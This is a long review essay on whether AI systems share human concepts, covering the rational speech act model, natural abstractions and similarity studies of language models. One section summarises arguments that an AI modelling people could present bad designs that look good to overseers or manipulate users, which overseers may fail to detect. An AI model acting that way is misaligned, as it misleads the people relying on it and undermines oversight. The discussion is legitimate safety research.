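Their first clue is that children learn words from very few examples. Suppose a child sees pictures made of three dots, each black or white. There are 2³ = 8 possible pictures. A new word might apply to any selection of them, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible meanings. If the child considered all the meanings equally likely, each labelled picture would eliminate half of them, and she would have to see all eight pictures to be sure of the meaning. With a million dots, she would need 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Yet a toddler who hears someone call one cow a "cow"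 can often point out another. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the box has far fewer possible outputs than there are variables in the child's head.

A commenter on the post objected that the number of possible outputs could still be immense, as long as children and adults start with similar expectations. If someone on Earth mentions "the moon", we know which moon they probably mean, even though the galaxy is full of moons. This seems right, but it changes the conclusion only slightly. A new word must have few *likely* meanings, and the speaker and listener must roughly agree on them.

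The second clue is that different people's boxes give matching outputs. Bob also hears the story Carol tells, and he and Alice mostly agree on what Carol said, even though his variables and Alice's are in different heads. The box should therefore output only variables that have a rough equivalent in other people's heads.

Wentworth and Lorell tested a very simple version of this idea on measurements of about 150 irises. They ran a program that sorts flowers into clusters twice, from different starting points, to stand in for Alice and Bob. They argue that two such sets of clusters must roughly correspond under three conditions:

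- Both models make the same predictions about new flowers.
- Within a cluster, knowing one measurement of a flower tells us nothing about its other measurements.
- It is still possible to identify a flower's cluster if any one measurement is missing.

Bob's uncertainty about his own label for a flower fell from about 1.57 bits to 0.22 bits once he heard Alice's label, so their clusters matched quite well. Alice could then teach Bob a word for each cluster with about one example, since he would already have the cluster and need only its name.

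This is a long way from human language. "Alice" and "Bob" were the same program, given the same four measurements of the same flowers. Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to allow for small differences in the two models' predictions, and they admit that clusters like these couldn't represent most everyday words. They also sketch a model for solid objects like teacups. A teacup keeps its shape over time and its parts all move together, so nouns might name clusters of shapes and verbs clusters of motions, such as free fall. They hope this could require only a shared sense of what is near what in space and time, but it is hard to see how the model would extend to a word like *serious*.

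Readers who knew more linguistics had other complaints. One disliked the post's dismissal of an enormous and varied field, and thought it ran together three sets of concepts, each smaller than the one before: those that people have, those that they can communicate, and those that have a settled word. This matters for a shared core, because two parties might be able to communicate a concept that neither has a word for. (Wentworth replied that he had deliberately written for people who had given up on linguistics, and that the computational work he had seen explained meaning only by relations between words.)

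Another commenter asked what the box should do with a single word. If Carol shouts "Ball!", she may be warning Alice to duck or remembering that they left the basketball at the court. Wentworth and Lorell have their listeners take everything literally and leave implied meaning for later. The commenter argued that implied meaning can't wait, because the box is supposed to pick out the literal part of what a listener learns, and nobody has said how to separate that part from the rest. The objection seems serious, since given "I have a rash", the box might output "rash = yes" and miss the request for help.

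Another objection was that these variables might have no description simpler than "whatever a human brain's way of learning produces". For example, someone who had a bad experience with a squirrel ten years ago may find the danger of squirrels very salient when nobody else does. If this is right, studying the output of the box runs into Sotala's problem again.

### Learning from what people write

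Most of the companies behind today's chatbots instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of human writing, without specifying either the concepts or the rules for forming them.

Training an AI to predict human text tends to produce a model of people, even if its developers don't want one. The AI can better predict how a message about a rash will continue if it works out whether the writer is a dermatologist or a frightened parent, and what that person knows and wants. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI trained on human text and video would be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in an artificial virtual environment.

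Such a system can learn more common sense from text than one might expect, at least if it can combine what it has read, even though people don't bother to write down what everyone knows. Lenat and Marcus note that a web search for whether people believe cats can breathe returns millions of pages about related questions and none about that one. In 2023, ChatGPT answered a similar question wrongly. It also wrote to them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Current chatbots rarely make mistakes as crude as these.

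Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine the two approaches, with Cyc checking what a language model produced. As a first step, they asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a particular day. In GPT-3's translation, which looked nearly right, the date had touched the object.

One commenter on the semantics post compared learning from text to drawing a map of a country from the approximate distances between its cities. With enough distances, the map closely resembles the real one. The comparison is good, but the distances fit a mirror image of the map equally well, which is the same problem as the swapped "left" and "right".

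Of these approaches, learning from text has produced by far the best conversational partners, but it gives engineers much less control over what the system learns about people. Anyone with access to Cyc can read its rule that people love their children, and delete it. A language model has no list of such rules, so its developers have to test it to find out what concepts and what model of people it has acquired.

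### How little a listener needs to know about the speaker

A system with an elaborate model of people might need only a small part of it to understand a sentence. The rational speech act model, which psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, shows how small that part can be.

Suppose a speaker has two friends. Ann is wearing glasses, and Ben is wearing glasses and a hat. The speaker wants to refer to one of them but can say only "glasses" or "hat". If the speaker says "glasses", she probably means Ann. Ben is wearing glasses too, but she would probably have said "hat" if she had meant him.

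The model has three stages. An imaginary literal listener knows only what the words mean, a speaker chooses her words with that listener in mind, and the actual listener reasons about the speaker:

L₀(m | w) ∝ T(w, m) · P(m)

S(w | m) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(m | w) − C(w)])

L₁(m | w) ∝ S(w | m) · P(m)

Here m is a friend she might mean and w is the word. T(w, m) is 1 if the word is true of that friend and 0 if it isn't. P(m) is the probability, before she speaks, that she means that friend. C(w) is the effort of using the word, and α, her "rationality", is how strongly she prefers the more informative word. The sign ∝ means we scale the results so the probabilities add up to 1.

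If both friends are equally likely, the cost term is zero for every word, and α is 1, the speaker's formula simplifies to S(w | m) ∝ L₀(m | w). The working follows.

| | Ann (glasses) | Ben (glasses and hat) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability on hearing "glasses" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener's probability on hearing "hat" | 0 | 1 |
| Probability that the speaker says "glasses" for this friend | 1 | 1/3 |
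| Probability that the speaker says "hat" for this friend | 0 | 2/3 |
| Actual listener's probability on hearing "glasses" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

To refer to Ben, the speaker compares how well each word would work. The literal listener would pick Ben with probability 1/2 on hearing "glasses" and 1 on hearing "hat", so she says "hat" twice as often. This means she says "glasses" with probability 1/3 for Ben, compared with 1 for Ann. On hearing "glasses", the actual listener therefore gives Ann a probability of 3/4. If the speaker chooses more carefully, this rises to 5/6 with α = 2 and 17/18 with α = 4.

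To make this inference, the listener has to share the concepts *glasses* and *hat* with the speaker. He also needs a tiny model of her that covers which words she might use, how much effort they take, how carefully she chooses, and that she is trying to pick someone out. He doesn't need to know about her childhood or her values.

The tiny model has to be accurate. If the speaker is learning English and doesn't know the word "hat", she will say "glasses" for either friend, and the probability that she means Ann drops to 1/2. Similarly, a chatbot might take "The rash is red" to imply that there are no blisters, because the patient would have mentioned them. That inference fails if she doesn't know that blisters matter. To avoid the mistake, the chatbot only needs to know that patients may not know this, or it can ask her about blisters.

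Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy AI to model what each person knows and cares about, and to keep revising that model for as long as the person uses the AI. This would help a chatbot decide how much to explain, but the example of Ann and Ben shows that a listener can sometimes understand a speaker with far less.

In our example, though, we told the listener that there were two friends and two words, and what the speaker was trying to do. A real listener has to work all of this out. The patient who wrote "The rash is red" could have said that it itched, that it was hot or that her son had one too, and she may want treatment, reassurance or a note for her employer. Setting up the problem may take a great deal of knowledge about people, even though the mathematics then requires very little knowledge of the speaker.

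### Reasons to keep people out of the model

Kumar and Garrabrant think that modelling people may be dangerous as well as laborious. One of their worries is that it makes a machine's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system has no model of people, their approval is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. But a system with a detailed model of what people approve of may have found a bad design that looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject. As he gets better at tests, his score becomes a worse measure of what he knows about the subject.

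The same thing could happen to the patient. If she asks why her rash isn't serious, a chatbot that knows only about skin can only give her reasons about skin. One that also knows what calms people down might give her whichever explanation does that, and she is the one who has to check it.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs, such as a programming mistake that makes a system pursue the opposite of what its designers intended. That would probably be much worse in a system that pursued human preferences than in one that solved puzzles. A system could also use a good model of the mistakes people make to manipulate them. They add that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling people, who pursue goals, might create parts of the system that pursue goals of their own. They think this last risk adds only a little.

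They admit that human models are hard to avoid. A transport network is for people, so it is hard even to describe the task of designing one without describing them. Puzzles contain some information about whoever made them. People who give explicit instructions nearly always leave out something they care about, which a system with no human model can't fill in.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, later debated the question with Garrabrant. He agreed that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, but he thought giving up human oversight would be worse. Overseers can make a system safer by commenting on how it reaches its answers as well as on the answers themselves, but it will inevitably learn about people from their comments. Shah also thought the amount of human modelling depended mostly on the task, so it made sense to steer AI towards physics and engineering rather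 than sales and marketing. Garrabrant replied that he was concerned with what overseers could detect. They might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he was much less hopeful that they could tell whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them.

*Thoughts on Human Models* concludes that we should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it's a bad one. That leaves little room for a chatbot with a shared core and a small model of its user. Shah preferred to think of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10, which seems more realistic. For example, knowing that patients may forget to mention blisters would hardly enable a chatbot to manipulate anyone.

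But keeping the model of the user small doesn't entirely answer Kumar and Garrabrant, because shared concepts can also carry information about people. *Worry* and *serious* carry a lot of information about what people want, while *skin*, *red* and *patch* carry very little. The patient relies on *serious* when she asks the chatbot to book an appointment, so a core that avoided human preferences altogether would leave out the concept she most needs the chatbot to share.

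### Whether a core could be enough

The best argument for a shared core of concepts is that it lets two parties ask each other questions instead of predicting the answers. A chatbot that doesn't know whether the patient would have mentioned blisters can ask whether she has any. To do so, it needs the concept of a blister, or at least *skin*, *bump* and *water*, but not a theory of her mind. People constantly rely on asking in this way. A dermatologist who met the patient five minutes ago knows almost nothing about her, yet they communicate well. Nobody has an exhaustive model of anybody else, so communication can't require one.

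The best reply is that the dermatologist can manage with so little knowledge of this patient because she already knows a great deal about people in general. In Cyc, a million rules weren't enough to capture such general knowledge in 1995, and tens of millions still left gaps in 2023. The chatbots that can hold a conversation on almost any subject learned from vast amounts of human writing, not from a small core. And asking questions helps only if somebody suspects a misunderstanding, which neither the patient nor the chatbot does in the case of *serious*.

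This reply is a persuasive argument against relying on a core of a few hundred or even a few thousand concepts. A minimal grounding set may be enough to define the other words in a dictionary, but it doesn't include the knowledge about horses and barns that a reader needs to work out what "its" refers to. The reply is a much weaker argument that a chatbot needs a model of the whole mind. Most of what Cyc's team wrote down in the horse example was about heads, and much of what a language model learns from text must be irrelevant to any particular conversation.

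The most plausible version of the proposal therefore requires a large body of shared knowledge about the world and about people in general, plus a small model of the person in the conversation, which the system corrects as they talk. This is much more than the word "core" suggests, though still well short of a complete human mind. The concepts that express human preferences would then be the hardest part of the core to get right, because an undetected mismatch in them does the most harm and because they are the concepts Kumar and Garrabrant would most like the machine to know less about.

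## How closely the concepts of AI systems match human ones

Companies that train a chatbot on human writing don't choose its concepts, so it could in principle end up with very strange ones. Some researchers doubt this, because they think any system that has to deal with our world will arrive at much the same concepts as we do. Others have started to directly compare AI systems' concepts with people's.

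### Why different minds might arrive at the same concepts

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) claimed that we could converse with intelligent aliens who wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. All problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, and Minsky argued that any intelligence needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage them.

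Suppose a scene has 50 features. They form 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a quadrillion. A creature that treated every combination as a new situation would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. It could learn by grouping features into objects, and Minsky saw no alternative that would evolve as easily.

Minsky also argued that some ideas have no close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. All the others that did anything interesting kept making a string of symbols longer by one, which is a kind of counting. Minsky concluded that an evolving mind would come across counting long before any alternative to it. Such alternatives are hard to construct. If we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has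 to be even, and by the time we have fixed everything else we have only renamed the numbers. If we treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, so we can no longer use the numbers to count objects.

Minsky called his own arguments very weak. He worked out only one example, arithmetic, and accepted that communication might fail with aliens far more advanced than us. We could refute him by finding an intelligence that solved hard new problems without any notion of objects or goals, or a simple process that resembled counting but was different. Even if he is right, a chatbot might share our concepts of number and cause but have a very odd concept of something like a rash.

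John Wentworth, who worked on the "semantics box" with David Lorell, makes a broader claim. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), has two parts:

- For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much simpler than the system itself, and these simple summaries are the concepts people typically use.
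- A wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same summaries.

To predict how a tank of gas will affect the machine around it, an engineer needs to know the gas's temperature, pressure and volume but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth argues that for science to work as it does, a few summary properties like these must often be enough to make predictions.

Wentworth doesn't expect every mind to have every natural concept, since people on a tropical island may never need *snow*. But he thinks natural concepts are well separated, so two minds that both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. If *serious* were a natural concept, the patient would have little reason to worry that an AI's concept of it differed slightly from the human one. Wentworth is less certain that human values are natural abstractions.

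The first part of the hypothesis would be false if predicting a system's distant effects usually required most of its details. The second would be false if machines that predicted the world equally well usually summarised it very differently. A single counterexample would be weak evidence against either part, because the claims are about "most" systems and "a wide variety" of minds. In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are, so the claim could be true even if his account is wrong. They also criticise the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to AI safety.

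Human concepts themselves vary, which complicates comparing them with those of AI systems. Traditional navigators in the Pacific follow their progress between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators were just as baffled by Western charts. Both methods get a boat to the right island, which suggests that there can be more than one way to represent the same ocean well.

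*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that how closely an AI's concepts match ours will depend on the kind of concept. Perceptual concepts such as *dog* are likely to match. We have replaced the ancient Greeks' physics but more or less kept their concept of a dog, and a more advanced machine might replace our physics too. Other concepts exist only because people invented an activity that needs them. Nobody would form the concept *pawn* by looking at a small piece of wood without already having the game of chess. *Rash* seems closer to *dog*, while *serious* is at least partly like *pawn* because it depends on social conventions.

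Shallow Review's overview of this research, *Natural abstractions*, estimates that only one to ten full-time researchers work on it. It also lists a more experimental paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. They hypothesize that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and sentences as shadows of one world.

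Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. But the best score was only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, and the team left open whether this was a high score. They acknowledged that pictures and text carry different information, since no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

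If better models stopped becoming more alike while they were still very different, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that models converge. Even if models do converge with each other, they would converge with humans only if human minds were moving toward the same concepts.

Chatbots are a poor test of why AI concepts might match human ones, because they learn from what people write. A chatbot could have our concept of a dog because the world makes that concept useful, or because it picked the concept up from us. A patient talking to a chatbot doesn't need to care which explanation is right, but it matters more to anyone who wants to predict whether the match will extend to things people have hardly written about.

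### How to measure a match

Representational similarity is how far two systems agree on which items are alike and which are not. The simplest way to measure it is to collect similarity ratings for pairs of items from both systems and correlate them. Suppose people and a model give these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog and cat | 0.6 | 0.8 |
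| Wolf and cat | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If x is the people's rating for a pair, y is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Here x̄ is about 0.633 and ȳ is about 0.667. The top of the fraction is 0.0433 and the bottom is √(0.1267 × 0.0467), or about 0.0769, so r is about 0.56. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no such relation.

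Like people, the model rates wolves and cats as the least alike, but it rates a dog as more like a cat than like a wolf. The correlation doesn't show which pairs they disagree on. It also ignores the general level of the ratings, so it would still be 0.56 if the model had rated every pair 0.3 lower. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 240 items give 28,680.

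This method has the great advantage of not requiring a common format. We can't directly compare a person's idea of a dog with the numbers inside a model, but we can compare which other things each treats as similar to dogs. Researchers get a model's similarities by asking it questions or by examining its embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents words. Because people don't agree perfectly with each other, careful studies also estimate a human ceiling, the correlation between the similarity judgments of two groups of people.

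### Categories and typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items from experiments in the 1970s in which Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists asked people how good an example each item was of a category such as *bird* or *furniture*. They examined the embeddings of more than 40 models, including models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT families.

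The researchers first used a program to sort each model's embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with random sorting getting about 0 and a perfect match getting 1. All the models did much better than chance, averaging about 0.55 at the layer where each did best. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that learn only which words occur near each other, came close to the large models. Sorting words into human categories such as birds and furniture therefore seems to require little more than the statistics of word use.

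The models did much worse at matching people's judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues correlated people's typicality ratings with how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that were best at separating categories matched the ratings less well.

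Typicality matters for communication because it helps people work out what others are likely to mean. Someone who mentions a bird on the shed roof is probably not talking about a penguin, and a listener who didn't know this would need a longer message. But the test may underestimate the models. A model could contain the information that robins are more typical birds than penguins, and output it when asked, even if its embedding for "robin" is no closer to the one for "bird" than its embedding for "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues couldn't examine GPT-5 or Claude because the developers of those models don't publish the embeddings.

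They also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people do, but lose nuance. This is less convincing, because part of their efficiency score is how spread out the embeddings are within each group, which is what the sorting program minimises. Human categories were therefore always likely to look inefficient by comparison.

### What brings a model closer to people

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects, such as "Is a lion more like a banjo or a car?" They used each model's answers to place the objects on a 30-dimensional map, putting objects close together if the answers marked them as similar. They then rotated and rescaled each map to fit a human map as closely as possible. The human map came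 from 4.7 million judgements in which 12,340 people picked the odd one out of three objects.

The best predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models with more parameters also fitted better, but size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for other features, such as how many numbers a model uses to represent each word. Training on images didn't help, and after the same adjustment it was associated with a slightly worse fit. This is somewhat at odds with the Platonic hypothesis, which suggests that training on images as well as text should help, but the study included few models trained on images.

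Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a commercial model from 2026. Several open models fitted the human map better than GPT-5.4 did, despite doing much worse on reasoning tests. Models with strong general knowledge also fitted it better than those without, so capability is part of the explanation but clearly not all of it. All the models tended to fit people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food.

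The effect of instruction tuning is hard to interpret, because a model without it may have the same concept of a lion as people do but be bad at answering questions. In that case, the extra training would improve its score without changing its concepts.

Engineers can also train models directly to match human concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They fitted one model to people's odd-one-out choices, used it to produce a very large number of similar choices for new pictures, and trained other vision models on these. The retrained models agreed with people more closely, on both fine distinctions and broad categories. They also got better at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising things in unfamiliar conditions. This is good evidence that training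 can improve a poor match. Pictures of everyday objects are an easy case, though, because people mostly agree on how to group them.

### Abstract concepts

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested whether models associate abstract concepts with the same kinds of things as people do. Someone who hears the word "art", for example, might think of a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. The researchers gave 293 abstract nouns to 21 models and asked for four properties or associations each time, using the instructions from an earlier experiment on people.

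Another model then sorted the answers into four kinds: things people perceive or do, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and word associations. This gave each noun a profile, such as half feelings and half word associations. For each kind, the researchers correlated each model's shares with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. The best model averaged about 0.37, compared with an estimated human ceiling of about 0.97.

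They repeated this with a second set of abstract and concrete words. In a separate test, they asked the models to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they associated each of 751 nouns with such things as colour, emotion, morality and time. The table gives the correlations with people for four of the 21 models.

| | Free answers, first set (abstract) | Free answers, second set (abstract) | Free answers, second set (concrete) | Ratings |
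|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 0.974 | 0.909 | 0.920 | about 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.469 | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.482 | 0.717 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.241 | 0.467 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.170 | 0.526 | 0.719 |

(The paper also gives 0.97 as the ceiling for concrete words and 0.78 for the ratings. If 0.78 is right, the best models are nearly as good as people at the rating task.)

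When they answered freely, the models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. On abstract words, they were also more like each other than like people, even though different companies had built them. We would expect this pattern if models were converging on something other than the human way of thinking. Greater size didn't help with free answers. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters came last of the 21 models on the first set, well behind the version with 4 billion.

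The first set of words came from a German experiment, so translation may explain some of the gap, but the second set gave much the same result. The sorting doesn't seem to be the problem, since the average correlation changed by only 0.014 when people re-sorted the answers of three leading models. Chlapanis and colleagues think the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but their figures only partly support this, because no model scored above 0.53 even on concrete words.

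A model that seldom mentions feelings in its free answers can still rate quite accurately how emotional a word is. The researchers also examined two Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into separate features. For most of the rated qualities, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at around 0.6 to 0.8. When they strengthened the feature for social content, the share of social answers rose by 14.7 percentage points. The models appear to have much of the relevant information but not to use it unless something prompts them to.

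### Idioms, sarcasm and slang

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had students and models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning each sentence was. Half were ordinary statements, idioms, emotional descriptions, jokes, sarcastic remarks and slang, such as "This food is gas", which is a compliment. The rest were altered versions, such as "The gas is food".

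The researchers compared the models' ratings with the students' in two ways. First, they averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the models' averages with the students'. Second, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as coordinates, calculated the distance between every pair of sentences, and correlated the models' distances with the students'. With the more detailed of two prompts, GPT-4 scored 0.76 on the first measure and 0.64 on the second. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, scored 0.30 and 0.19.

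A model can do better on the first measure because errors can cancel out in an average. If it overrates the sarcasm of one idiom and underrates that of another, its average for idioms may still be right, but the distances between those sentences will be wrong. Bollepally and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that people and models have different underlying representations of language. But both scores come from the same ratings, so neither directly measures what happens inside a model.

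It is also hard to say how large the gap is, because the paper reports that two groups of students agreed with each other on the second measure at 0.95 to 1 in one part and at 0.75 to 0.85 in another. By the lower figures, GPT-4 was not very far behind.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but Bollepally and colleagues also tested newer and larger models from Google's Gemma series. Gemma 4 did fairly well on the distances between sarcastic remarks (0.71) and between slang sentences (0.69), but the score for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series.

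### Why the studies disagree

Some studies find that the concepts of AI systems are broadly human and others that they are barely human, partly because the studies test different items. Perceptible objects come in groups that nearly everyone recognises, and many texts mention robins and sparrows in similar ways. People's associations with *justice* depend more on feelings and experiences that they may not write down. This difference fits the prediction that perceptual concepts will match best, though *The Grounding Gap* shows that concrete words don't guarantee a close match.

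The form of the question matters at least as much. Claude Opus 4.6's answers seem quite similar to people's when it rates words for emotion, but not at all similar when it lists whatever comes to mind. Most of the gap appears in the second task, where the model has to choose which quality to consider instead of being given one. A study that used only the first task would therefore reach a very different conclusion about the model from a study that used only the second.

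Studies of a model's behaviour can also find a closer or weaker match with human concepts than studies of its internal states. The Gemma models contained features that tracked people's ratings better than the models' own answers did. A model could also answer as people do about which birds are typical even if its embeddings did not reflect typicality. Researchers who examine embeddings must also choose a layer and a distance measure, and Shani and colleagues got different results from different layers.

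The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and AI has advanced since. Later models may well do better at rating words, because larger models usually did. There is less reason to expect improvement in free answers, where Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, came first on the first set of words and Gemini 3.1 Pro came seventeenth.

### What a correlation leaves out

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that two parties mean the same things by their words. A chatbot that had swapped "left" and "right" could still score 1, because the two words are about equally similar to "up", "knee" and nearly everything else.

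A high correlation can also hide the one disagreement that matters, which was Fodor and Lepore's worry about similarity in general. Imagine that a dermatologist and a chatbot each sort 100 rashes into serious and not serious. The dermatologist counts 20 as serious. The chatbot picks out 19 of the same 20, misses the scatter of tiny spots, and makes no other mistakes. If we write 1 for serious and 0 for not serious, the correlation between their judgements is

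(19 × 80) / √(20 × 80 × 19 × 81) ≈ 0.97.

That is as good as the human ceiling for abstract nouns, and the patient with the dangerous infection still doesn't get her appointment.

A low correlation doesn't prove that communication will fail, either. Most of these tests measure something close to a conception, and two people can understand each other despite having very different conceptions. A philosopher who thinks communication requires only shared referents could accept all of these results without changing her view. None of the studies gave two parties a joint task and checked whether they understood each other.

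The results may still help predict where misunderstandings will occur. Models seem more likely to go wrong when they have to decide what is relevant than when a person specifies it. If a chatbot has to judge whether a rash is serious, it may give too little weight to pain or fear, even though it could explain exactly how both relate to illness. A patient who wants it to consider pain would be wise to ask for that explicitly.

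## How partners settle meanings in conversation

In the similarity tests, the models and the people never talked to each other. People's concepts differ too, but people in conversation often notice a misunderstanding and agree on better wording. If a patient and a chatbot can do the same, how well their concepts match at the start matters less.

### From eleven words to two

Psychologists study this process with reference games. Two partners see the same pictures, which have no ordinary names. The pictures are often tangrams, figures made from simple geometric shapes. One partner, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, describe what the partners do roughly as follows:

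1. The director proposes a description.
2. The matcher accepts it, often just by moving on, or shows that it isn't clear.
3. If it isn't clear, one of them repairs it, adds to it or replaces it.
4. They repeat this until both accept a description, then go on to the next picture.

Throughout, the partners try to keep their joint effort low. Offering a rough description and letting the matcher ask about it is often less work for the director than composing a perfect one.

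*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a director first describes a figure as "a dog smiling and looking left with its tail pointed up". The matcher might ask which way the tail points, or say that two of the figures look like dogs. Once they have agreed on the figure, the director can leave out the tail and the direction, because both remember which one they settled on. A few rounds later the director just calls it "happy dog". *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair whose first exchange about a figure took 54 words and six turns. Their third took 11 words and their sixth took four, each in two turns.

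In 1996, the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact. Two partners agree temporarily on how to describe a particular thing and how to see it. Another pair might see the same shape differently, for example as a chair. People tend to keep using the agreed name even when a shorter one would do, but they don't necessarily use it with a new partner.

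Taking part in a conversation helps people understand it. In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark found that people who overheard a director's descriptions were worse at identifying the figures than the matcher, who, unlike the overhearers, could ask questions.

How carefully partners check that they understand each other depends on what they are doing. An air traffic controller needs to be certain that the pilot has understood, while people chatting in a checkout queue can leave a lot unchecked. A patient with a possible infection should probably check carefully, as the controller does.

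### Whether a pact is only a name

"Happy dog" could be just a proper name for one figure, like the names in Kripke's theory. If so, agreeing on it wouldn't bring the partners' concepts closer together.

To test this, Ji and colleagues had both partners in 151 pairs separately describe 20 tangrams. Each pair then played a reference game with ten other tangrams, some of which looked like the original ones, and finally described the original 20 again. Partners' descriptions of figures they had never discussed became more alike. More similar figures also got more similar descriptions, as we would expect if the partners had come to see the shapes more similarly.

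The effect was small, about 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. It was slightly larger for figures that resembled ones the pair had discussed repeatedly, but the statistical evidence for that difference was mixed. Some of the effect may therefore come simply from playing the game together.

Ji and colleagues also found that people communicated faster, in fewer words and with fewer mistakes when discussing figures that most people already name in the same way. Conversation can make partners' meanings more alike, but it works better if those meanings are similar to begin with.

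### Twelve baskets

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested whether an AI system could play either role, director or matcher, in a game with photographs of baskets. The director saw 12 baskets in a particular order and had to get the matcher to reproduce it from a set that included extra baskets. Partners could type as much as they liked and played four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly.

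Of the 89 pairs, 32 were entirely human. The human pairs got 80% of the baskets right in the first round and over 90% in the last, while using fewer and fewer words. One pair tried several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds and had settled on "scary rodent" by the third, with some of that wording coming from the matcher.

Pairs of AIs started at 92.2% and fell to 76.6%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and didn't use fewer later. An AI matcher typically repeated the whole description where a human matcher would type "got it".

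The steepest decline was in games where the AI described baskets to a person. These pairs started at 85% and lost about 15 percentage points a round. In one game, the matcher saw that two baskets fitted the AI's description and asked for more detail. The AI explained that the right one had a narrower band below the rim, and the matcher placed it correctly. In the second round, the matcher had to ask about the band again. In the third, the AI described a different basket, one with a cat's head, and the matcher made a mistake. A human director facing the same two baskets could mention "the one we worked hard on last time".

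In pairs where a person gave the descriptions and the AI did the matching, accuracy started lower than in any other group and didn't improve, even though these pairs exchanged the most messages.

### Fifty rounds of tangrams

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for pairs of AIs. They used GPT-5 in October 2025 with reasoning set to low. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams and took turns as director. The director sent one description and the matcher chose a figure, without any discussion. Both then received the correct answer and the matcher's choice.

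The table compares accuracy in the two experiments.

| | Baskets, first round | Baskets, last round | Tangrams, first ten rounds | Tangrams, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% | over 90% | 81% | 93% |
| Two AIs | 92.2% | 76.6% | 56% | 99% |
| AI describes to a person | 85% | far lower | – | – |
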